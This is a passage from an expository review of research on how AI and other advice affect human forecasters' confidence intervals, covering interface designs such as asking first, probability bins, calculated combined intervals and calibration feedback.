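Another 30 people used a model that asked questions instead of giving answers. Of these, 30% became cyborgs, compared with 21% in the main study. With groups this small, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

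Human input may also add little to a strong model. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) judged forecasts for 30 live Kickstarter fundraising campaigns by how well they ranked the campaigns. The best model put nearly four in five pairs of campaigns in the right order, and teams of people and AI did no better. If the same were true of oil prices, the analyst should adopt the AI system's interval unchanged, provided it was well calibrated, which rankings cannot show.

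There is little sign so far that AI errors have spread to experienced forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined probabilities that people had posted on Metaculus and found no evidence that these forecasters had picked up language models' biases. The study was a natural experiment that did not randomly assign people to use AI, and Metaculus users care more than most people about calibration.

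### Markets with human and automated traders

In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) ran a market in which 97 researchers traded alongside automated AI traders in April 2023. They traded contracts on whether 30 published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. The AI traders had learned from 402 earlier replications and were much simpler than today's language models. A contract's final price was used as the market's probability. Chakravorti and colleagues did not collect individual probabilities, intervals or unaided first forecasts, although they ran separate markets without AI traders in three of the six fields.

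Markets that combined people and automated traders had a lower average error than markets of automated traders alone in four fields and a higher one in the other two, marketing and education. In psychology, markets of people alone did best by a wide margin.

Chakravorti and colleagues measured the absolute distance between the final price and the outcome (0 or 1), a measure that rewards overconfidence. A forecaster who thinks a finding has a 60% chance of holding up gets the lowest expected error by saying 100%. With squared error, which Ming used, the forecaster does best by saying 60%.

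The choice of measure matters here because the human traders made the prices more extreme. Final prices ranged from 35% to 90% in the mixed markets, but only from 61% to 76% with automated traders alone. Adding people hardly made the forecasts more informative, though. On Ming's scale, the final prices score 24.6 for the mixed markets and 24.9 for the automated traders alone, both barely better than answering 50% every time.

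### Advice from two AI systems

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, 69 people who took part for a university course played the manager of a fictional city and predicted quantities such as the number of applications for a grant. Before receiving advice, they gave a single-number forecast and a confidence rating. The "AI" advice was numbers the researchers had chosen beforehand.

When participants saw both AI recommendations, the fitted weights were 0.37 for the enterprise system and 0.28 for the personal one, compared with 0.65 and 0.55 when each appeared alone. The remaining 0.35 went to participants' own forecasts, the same weight as when they saw only the enterprise system.

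If participants had considered the two systems independent, and each as precise as when it appeared alone, they should have reduced the weight on their own forecast to about 0.25. Under the formula given earlier, they could then have narrowed their intervals to 50% of the original width, compared with 59% for the enterprise system alone. Instead, they revised their forecasts as if the second system added no information. This would be sensible if they expected two AI systems to make similar mistakes, but they may have been reluctant to put even less weight on their own forecast.

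The confidence ratings might help distinguish between these explanations, but the published analysis covers only the forecasts and whether people obtained the advice. It is also not certain that people relied more on the enterprise system when each system appeared alone, because the mean of each person's weight of advice was slightly higher for the personal system (0.41 versus 0.38).

In some later rounds, the researchers made the enterprise system's advice wrong by the same amount as the personal AI's, but in the opposite direction, so the midpoint of the two recommendations was exactly right. Participants' average error was 24.9 in these rounds and 30.3 with unadjusted advice, a difference that could be due to chance. The method would be risky for people giving intervals, because they might reasonably take the gap the researchers created between the two systems as a sign of uncertainty.

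Participants often went without the personal AI's recommendation when they had to type a code to see it. They obtained it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and the time limit was ten seconds, and in 25% when the code had ten characters and the limit was sometimes shorter. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained it in a round that required a code. Experiments that display advice automatically may therefore overstate how much AI changes people's forecasts at work.

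### How company staff change computer forecasts

Companies have combined computer forecasts with human judgment for decades. Usually the software produces a forecast and staff then adjust it, so company records show how staff changed the forecast but not what they would have predicted without seeing it.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, collected more than 60,000 software forecasts from four companies based in Britain. On average, staff changed 75% of them. At the three non-retail companies, the changes lowered the average percentage error by only 3.6 percentage points. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Downward adjustments helped more than upward ones, over a third of which went in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin concluded that the forecasters were too confident that their changes would improve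 accuracy, but could not measure overprecision because the data contained only single-number forecasts.

The fourth company, a national retailer, seemed to do much worse. Its upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. Fildes and Goodwin found that the staff often forecast high enough to cover all but the most extreme demand, instead of forecasting the most likely sales. They might, for example, raise a forecast from 500 units to 550. In effect, they were giving the upper bound of an interval without deciding what probability it should have. Other managers could easily have mistaken it for a best estimate, and a researcher who treats every change to an AI forecast as a change of belief could make the same mistake.

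Chakravorti and colleagues summarise two more recent field studies. In a bakery business, AI forecasts of the next day's sales improved accuracy and reduced waste, but total sales fell. One possible reason is that a shop that bakes only the expected amount will often run out, so it also needs to know the upper end of the range. In a large retail experiment by Revilla and colleagues, automated forecasts did best when demand was highly uncertain and the horizon was short, while human involvement improved accuracy in stable conditions over longer horizons. Both studies examined the accuracy of sales forecasts, not the calibration of ranges.

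In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants improved on a language model's recommended stock orders, and often departed from them most just after a spike in demand. An order combines expected demand with a safety margin, so a larger order could mean that the person expected higher sales or was less certain. Some companies may stop relying on people to make these adjustments. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent adjusts the statistical forecast, using a limited set of actions and giving evidence for each.

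### Company forecasts that include ranges

The best evidence on ranges in business comes from a study that did not involve AI advice. *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher, 2025) surveyed 6,594 American firms, most of them small, up to ten times between 2019 and 2024. The firms predicted their next three months' sales through a payments company, whose records showed the true figure. From the fifth survey on, they also gave a lowest, a highest and one or more middle figures, with a probability for each.

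Actual sales fell outside the range between a firm's lowest and highest estimates 39.4% of the time. The variance implied by the firms' answers was a little under half the true variance, so the firms were clearly overprecise. This may partly reflect a lack of effort, because firms earned a bonus if their best estimate was within 10% of actual sales but nothing extra for a well-calibrated range.

In a randomised trial, some firms saw a dashboard of their own recent sales before forecasting. The dashboard reduced their bias and overprecision, and raised the share of estimates within 10% of actual sales by about two percentage points. The improvement did not last into later surveys, even though firms could look up the same figures in their accounts. Practice exercises and prompts to consider different scenarios had no measurable effect on overprecision.

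This trial compared firms with and without the dashboard, and did not collect ranges from the same firm before and after it saw the dashboard. The same design could test whether AI forecasts improve calibration on average, but it would not show how individual forecasters revise their ranges.

Companies could collect this evidence themselves. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a proposed system for forecasting drug sales, would store the baseline forecast, the machine's forecast, the staff-adjusted forecast and the published forecast. The company could then calculate how much each step improved accuracy. If it also stored ranges, it could use the interval score to check whether staff made the machine's ranges better or worse, although reviewers who received the hardest cases might look worse than they were. To learn how the AI changed an analyst's range, the company would also have to ask for that range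 before showing the AI's forecast, because none of the four stored forecasts records what the analyst believed beforehand.

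## Interface designs tested for keeping human intervals calibrated

The width of a forecaster's interval can decide whether anyone else checks the forecast. Suppose a supervisor reviews every forecast whose 90% interval has an upper bound above 118. A forecaster who gives 80 to 120 triggers a review. If the forecaster narrows the interval to 95 to 110, relying on an AI system, the supervisor doesn't review it, even though the best estimate has risen from 100 to 102.5 and is now closer to the limit.

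In effect, the rule calls for a review when the forecaster sees more than a 5% chance of a value above 118. If the forecaster's beliefs follow a bell curve, that chance falls from about 7% to about 1 in 3,000. An accurate AI system could justify the change, and a review would then waste the supervisor's time. But suppose the new interval, like most people's 90% intervals, has only a 50% chance of containing the true value. A well-calibrated 90% interval would then have been about 84 to 121, and the supervisor should have reviewed the forecast.

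An interface could collect the forecaster's interval before showing the AI's, reword the question, calculate the combined interval, or show how often past intervals contained the truth. Researchers have tested all four ideas, mostly without AI.

### Asking for the person's interval first

People who see advice before forming their own view may not realise how much it has influenced them. Koehler and Beauregard (2006), in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, tested this with University of Waterloo students, who estimated the years of 100 historical events. Some gave their own estimate before seeing another student's, and others saw the other student's estimate first.

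Everyone then judged the chance that the correct year lay in a range the computer had drawn around the other student's estimate. For an estimate of 1920, the range was 1910 to 1930. By this point both groups had the same information, so they should have been equally confident.

| Experiment | Ranges containing the correct year | Average confidence, own estimate first | Average confidence, advice first |
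|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (80 advised students) | 18.5% | 48.1% | 53.1% |
| 2 (151 students) | 15% | 50.9% | 54.3% |
| 3 (88 students) | 15% | 48.8% | 54.4% |

In the third experiment, the researchers asked the advice-first group to write down what they would have guessed without the advice. These guesses were a median of 20 years from the advice, compared with 55 years for students who had answered before seeing it. The advice-first group could not undo the advice's influence, and they seem to have taken the closeness of their guesses to the advice as a sign that it was right. When Koehler and Beauregard adjusted for this distance, the difference in confidence between the groups disappeared.

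The same experiment shows how a company could misjudge an AI system's influence. The advice-first students moved 32% of the way from their "own" estimates to the advice, and the others moved 38%. By this measure the advice-first group looks no more influenced, although its final answers were closer to the advice (a median of 12 years away, versus 21 for the others). An analyst's "own view" is therefore a poor baseline if the analyst records it after reading the AI's forecast.

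Asking first removed only 9% to 14% of the advice-first group's overconfidence, so students were still overconfident. The students also rated their confidence in a range around someone else's estimate, not in their own intervals. Koehler and Beauregard cite an earlier study by Richard Block and David Harper in which people did give intervals, and those who had seen another person's estimate were more overconfident than those who had not. But that comparison does not show that asking first would have helped.

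An experiment that showed people survey results instead of advice gives some support for asking first. Kim, Kayongo and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian-Assisted Inference from Visualized Data*, asked some participants for an estimate and an interval before showing them a survey result, and showed others the result without asking first. As a group, those who had answered first ended up closer to what Bayes' rule prescribes. The comparison is indirect because the researchers didn't know what the others believed beforehand and had to assign them a typical first answer taken from other participants. Group results can also mislead, as in the 2019 study, where a group looked roughly Bayesian although few of its members were.

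The main evidence against asking people for their own estimate before showing them others' estimates comes from people who had no opinion of their own. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked 67 students to estimate the calories in various foods. One group knew what the food was, gave an estimate, and then saw five other people's estimates. A "blindfolded" group saw six estimates for a food identified only by a letter.

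The blindfolded students' final answers missed by 66 calories on average, compared with 76 for students who knew the food. The blindfolded students were also less confident, giving their answers a 47% chance of being within 15% of the truth, compared with 56% for the other group. They weighed the six estimates fairly evenly, while students who knew the food kept their first answer about half the time.

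A second experiment weakens this objection to asking people for their own estimate first. Nobody gave a first estimate, but people who knew the food still missed by 76 calories. The harm seems to have come from having an opinion, whether or not people had typed it in. An interface that skips the question would therefore not get the benefit of hiding what the food was.

In a third experiment, blindfolded people answered and then learned the name of the food. Their confidence rose from 44% to 60%, but their average error stayed about the same, 64 calories before and 66 after. The other group's average error was 78 calories. A forecaster could copy this procedure by combining several AI forecasts before learning what they were about, but this would be awkward in practice. With a single AI forecast, a blindfolded person could do little except adopt it. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel also accept that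 people who know more than their advisors may have good reason to favour their own opinion.

Seeing advice first might improve some estimates because, as Koehler and Beauregard point out, it pulls people towards the advice, which could offset their habit of giving advice too little weight. But asking for the forecaster's own interval first gives a supervisor a record of it. The supervisor could apply the limit of 118 to both the original and revised intervals, so that a forecaster who moved from 80–120 to 95–110 would still trigger a review. This would catch some unjustified narrowing but lead to more reviews, and none of these experiments tested it.

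### Changing how the interface asks

Another approach is to change the question so that people give wider intervals, for instance by asking for each bound separately ("What value are you 95% sure it will stay below?"). Asking this way raised the hit rate in the experiment with 80% intervals described earlier, but not in an experiment in Haran's doctoral thesis, *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*. Haran proposes having people spread probabilities over a row of bins instead.

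A person using this method might see bins of 80–90, 90–100 and so on, and give each one a probability, with the total fixed at 100%. A program then works out the interval. It starts with the most likely bin and adds neighbouring bins until it reaches 90%, taking only part of the last bin if necessary. Here is an example:

| Bin | 80–90 | 90–100 | 100–110 | 110–120 | 120–130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
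| Probability | 10% | 30% | 40% | 15% | 5% |

The three bins from 90 to 120 hold 85% of the probability. To reach 90%, the program adds the upper half of the 80–90 bin, which holds another 5%, and reports an interval of 85 to 120.

Haran compared this method with direct questions in three experiments. Participants in the first two predicted the high temperature in a city a month later, and those in the third estimated when twentieth-century US presidents were first elected.

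| Task | People | Hit rate of direct 90% intervals | Hit rate of 90% intervals from bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh temperature | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Washington temperature | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Presidents' election years | 334 | 54% | 77% |

In the Pittsburgh experiment, separate bounds also had a hit rate of 74%, but the resulting intervals were on average about 10°F wider than the direct ones, partly because a few people gave extremely wide bounds.

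The midpoints of the intervals from bins were no closer to the truth in any of the experiments, so the higher hit rates seem to come mainly from the intervals being wider. For the presidents, the intervals averaged 36 years with bins and 18 without. The exact hit rates for temperatures depend on very few outcomes, since the high in Pittsburgh was between 67°F and 73°F on every day people forecast. The presidents are a better test because the 16 different answers were spread across the century.

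Bin width also affects the intervals people give. In the Washington experiment, people who had twice as many bins used only about 50% more of them, so finer bins led to narrower intervals. When the bins were 10°F wide, it made no difference whether they covered 100 or 200 degrees. A designer could make forecasters look more or less certain by changing the bin width.

Hu and Simmons (2022), in *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, argue that people who spread probabilities over bins of possible outcomes may give wider intervals without becoming less confident. In ten studies, participants predicted sports results or other people's preferences, and some also filled in bins. Everyone then answered the same questions about how sure they were of their best guess.

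In one study, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. They gave their predictions a 60% chance of being within five points of the actual score, but only 38% were. Filling in bins raised the stated chance by about 4 percentage points. Across the nine studies that had a comparison group with no extra task, the change ranged from a 1-point decrease to a 5-point increase. Five of the changes were statistically significant, and all five were increases. Confidence also rose when people filled in the bins before making their best guess, so the order made little difference.

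Like Haran's participants, these participants usually gave wider intervals with bins, so the results do not contradict each other. But some of the extra width may be an artefact of the task. In two of the studies, one group first ticked every outcome they considered possible and then filled in the bins. Over 60% of them gave some probability to outcomes they had not ticked, possibly because they felt that every bin displayed should contain something.

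Other ways of getting people to consider alternatives did not reliably help. People who gave second and third guesses reported slightly more confidence in their first. Ticking the possible outcomes without giving probabilities lowered confidence a little in one study and had no clear effect in two others.

Research by Soll and colleagues on quantities such as commuting times may explain part of this pattern. Participants also used bins, and their confidence still exceeded their accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average. Bins could remind people that outcomes vary, which would widen their intervals, without getting them to widen the intervals further to account for their own ignorance.

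In one of these experiments, with 594 people, some participants received the median of each distribution, for example the median household income in a city. Their answers were better centred but just as spread out as everyone else's, so the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from about 11 points to 8. An accurate AI estimate could improve calibration in the same way, even if forecasters didn't change the width of their intervals.

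This account does not explain why confidence in the best guess went up. Hu and Simmons suggest that people persuade themselves. Most participants gave more than half the probability to the three bins nearest their guess, and seeing how little they had given to the other bins may have reassured them.

Whether bins help a supervisor therefore depends on who decides when to review a forecast. If a program applies the limit of 118 to the interval, bins will probably lead to more reviews, including some for outcomes the forecaster considers impossible. If forecasters ask for a review only when they feel unsure, bins might lead to fewer. A designer could also put the edge of a bin at 118 and read off the chance of exceeding it, which would be more direct than working out an interval first. None of these studies tested that, and none gave people any advice.

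Haran also found that people gave wider direct intervals after using bins, an average of 21 years for the presidents compared with 16 before. Hu and Simmons could not reproduce this effect in what they considered a cleaner test, so it is unclear whether a short exercise with bins would improve a forecaster's later work.

### Calculating the combined interval

An interface that has the forecaster's interval can calculate how new information should change it. In an example from Kim and colleagues, someone thinks a candidate has a 51% chance of winning an election, with a 95% interval of 47% to 55%. A new poll then puts the chance at 60%, with an interval of 57% to 63%.

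The margins are 4 points for the person and 3 for the poll. By the earlier formula for independent errors, the weight on the poll should be:

4² / (4² + 3²) = 16/25 = 0.64

The new best estimate is 51 + 0.64 × 9, or about 57%. The new margin is 4 × 3 / √(4² + 3²) = 2.4 points, which gives an interval of 54% to 59%.

The researchers tested two ways of helping people make this kind of revision. The larger experiment behind the idea recruited 4,800 participants online in the United States. Each participant saw a survey result about either the share of assisted living residents with dementia (42%) or the share of adults who thought third-trimester abortion should always be illegal (37%). The stated sample size was either 158 or 5,208.

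Two-thirds of the participants first gave a best estimate and then dragged the ends of a slider to show how unsure they were. A line of text repeated the answer in words, for example that the percentage was almost certainly between 15% and 33% and most likely around 23%. These participants then saw one of four displays:

- the survey result and its sample size;
- the result with a shaded 95% interval;
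- the result, the shaded interval and an "uncertainty analogy" comparing the amount of information in the survey with the amount in the person's first answer;
- the result, the shaded interval and the new interval calculated from the person's first answer.

The program produced the analogy by converting each first answer into an equivalent sample size. If someone's first answer was as uncertain as a survey of 20 people, the smaller survey contained about 8 times as much information as that answer, and the larger one about 260 times as much.

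Participants gave a new estimate and interval on the next screen. The table shows how often a randomly chosen person who had one of the two aids would come closer to Bayes' rule than a randomly chosen person who saw only the shaded interval. A figure of 50% would mean the aid made no difference.

| Survey | Sample | Analogy | Calculated interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | 158 | 57% | 59% |
| Abortion | 158 | 59% | 59% |
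| Dementia | 5,208 | No reliable gain | 56% |
| Abortion | 5,208 | No reliable gain | No reliable gain |

With the small sample, both the analogy and the calculated interval helped a little on both subjects. With the large sample, only the calculated interval helped, and only for dementia. Kim and colleagues suggest that people struggle to use a very large multiplier. People who saw the analogy were also the most likely to overshoot the survey's result. Distrust may explain why the calculated interval didn't help with the large abortion survey. Participants read that this survey came from a media outlet and the dementia figures from a national health agency, and they thought the abortion data slightly more likely to have been manipulated.

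The calculated interval mostly helped people center their estimates correctly. Neither aid clearly reduced errors in interval width, although the analogy may have done so for the small dementia survey. Most people remained less certain than Bayes' rule prescribes, even just after seeing the recommended interval. About 30% were more certain than it prescribes after a small survey, and fewer than 17% after a large one.

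The experiment also measured success by how closely people followed Bayes' rule, not by how often their intervals contained the true value. Following the rule can make calibration worse when a stated interval is too narrow. Suppose an AI system, rather than a poll, had supplied the 57% to 63% interval in the election example. The interface would recommend 54% to 59% in every row of the next table.

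| What is true of the two stated intervals | Long-run hit rate of the recommended interval | Correct 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Both accurate, independent errors | 95% | 54–59 |
| Both accurate, errors correlated at 0.5 | 89% | 55–61 |
| The person's should be twice as wide | 83% | 56–62 |
| The AI's should be twice as wide | 75% | 50–57 |
| Both should be twice as wide | 67% | 52–62 |

If only the AI's interval is too narrow, the recommendation gives the AI too much weight and makes the person too certain. The recommendation's typical error is then slightly larger than the person's would be without advice. A persuasive display would make things worse in this case, because participants who ignored part of the recommendation would do better than those who copied it.

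A designer could reduce this problem by using past errors to set the widths entered into the formula, for both the AI system's interval and the forecaster's. Conformal prediction does this for AI intervals. The program also needs an estimate of how much the two sets of errors overlap. A company without records of past errors would be giving its forecasters a precise answer based on guesses.

Still, a simple calculation can beat unaided judgment. In the calorie experiments by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, a plain average of the available estimates missed by about 55 calories, less than either the blindfolded group or the group that knew the food. The researchers did not ask for intervals, so this shows only that averaging improves the best estimate. Equal weights were sensible there because the advisors were a random selection of other people, but they could be a poor choice for one analyst and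 one AI system.

### Giving feedback on calibration

Forecasters can also learn from how often their past intervals contained the truth. Bolger and Önkal-Atay (2004), in *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions*, asked people to predict ranges for future values in series of numbers, gave them feedback, and then asked for ranges on new series. People were overconfident at first and became significantly better calibrated after the feedback.

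They did not achieve this just by giving enormous ranges. They seem mainly to have learned to judge how noisy each series was, and so which forecasts needed wider ranges. This is more useful than general caution, which was all people seemed to learn from the conservative AI display in the blood-cell experiment.

The forecasters worked without advice, so the study does not show whether feedback keeps people calibrated when they can see an AI system's interval. Two experiments described earlier suggest it might. Seeing the correct answers made people's confidence drift less towards an AI system's and helped them tell an accurate advisor from an agreeable one.

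Feedback is harder to provide in real forecasting. An analyst who makes one forecast a quarter needs seven and a half years to collect 30 outcomes, which are still too few to detect a modest improvement. Practice on past data would be faster. A company could show analysts old cases whose outcomes they don't know, together with the interval the AI system would have given at the time. But the system's training data must not include those outcomes, or its intervals would look more reliable than they are.

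The interface should report hit rates for the analyst's first and final intervals separately, because the final hit rate alone doesn't show whether the AI helped. It should also separate questions on which the AI agreed with the analyst from those on which it disagreed. In the earlier example of an overprecise person with an accurate advisor, advice raised the overall hit rate but lowered it on questions where the two agreed. An analyst who saw only the overall hit rate would have no reason to stop narrowing intervals when the AI agrees.

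A company could use the same records to correct intervals without retraining anyone. If an analyst's final 90% intervals contain the truth less than 90% of the time, a program could widen each one by the percentage needed to fix this before applying the limit of 118. The company would need to update the correction regularly, because an analyst who knew about it might start giving narrower intervals.

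### What happened when hospital staff saw AI intervals

None of the experiments above used an interval from an AI system. The advice came from other people, the calculated intervals combined people's beliefs with survey data, and the studies of bins and feedback included no advice. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) showed forecast intervals in an AI tool to people who might use it at work, but did not ask these people for their own intervals.

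The participants were 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom planned nurses' shifts. They used a prototype that forecast demand for care and the number of unplanned absences over the next 30 days. One version showed only the forecasts. Another added shaded 95% intervals and a button that explained them. A third also let staff compare the previous month's forecasts with what had happened.

Staff often misread the shading, even though the explanation had told them that a wider area meant a less certain forecast. When asked to name the days when the forecast of care demand was least uncertain, they scored an average of 0.38 with the intervals and 0.28 with the added history, where 1 means naming all the right days and no others. For the days with the most uncertain absence forecasts, the average scores were 0.31 and 0.50.

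A planner who cannot pick out the widest interval on a chart is unlikely to give it the right weight, which is a problem for every design that relies on people to notice width. People did respond to width in the house-price experiments, where they saw one range at a time, stated in numbers. Planners reading a month of shaded forecasts may need similar help, such as a list of the most uncertain days.

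The intervals also lowered staff's average confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7. When staff also saw a history comparing past forecasts with outcomes, the average was 4.4, which was not reliably different from either. Rollwagen and colleagues found no significant relationship between confidence and performance, so it is unclear whether the drop brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy. The history might have helped people judge the system, but everyone saw that version last, so practice could explain any improvement.

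Staff did much better when asked on which days they needed to change the shift plan, scoring at least 0.94 with every version. The screen highlighted these days, which probably made the question easy. A forecasting tool could flag any interval that crosses 118 instead of expecting a supervisor to notice it. The flag would only be as reliable as the interval, and this study could not test the intervals' reliability because the researchers drew them by hand to suit the tasks.
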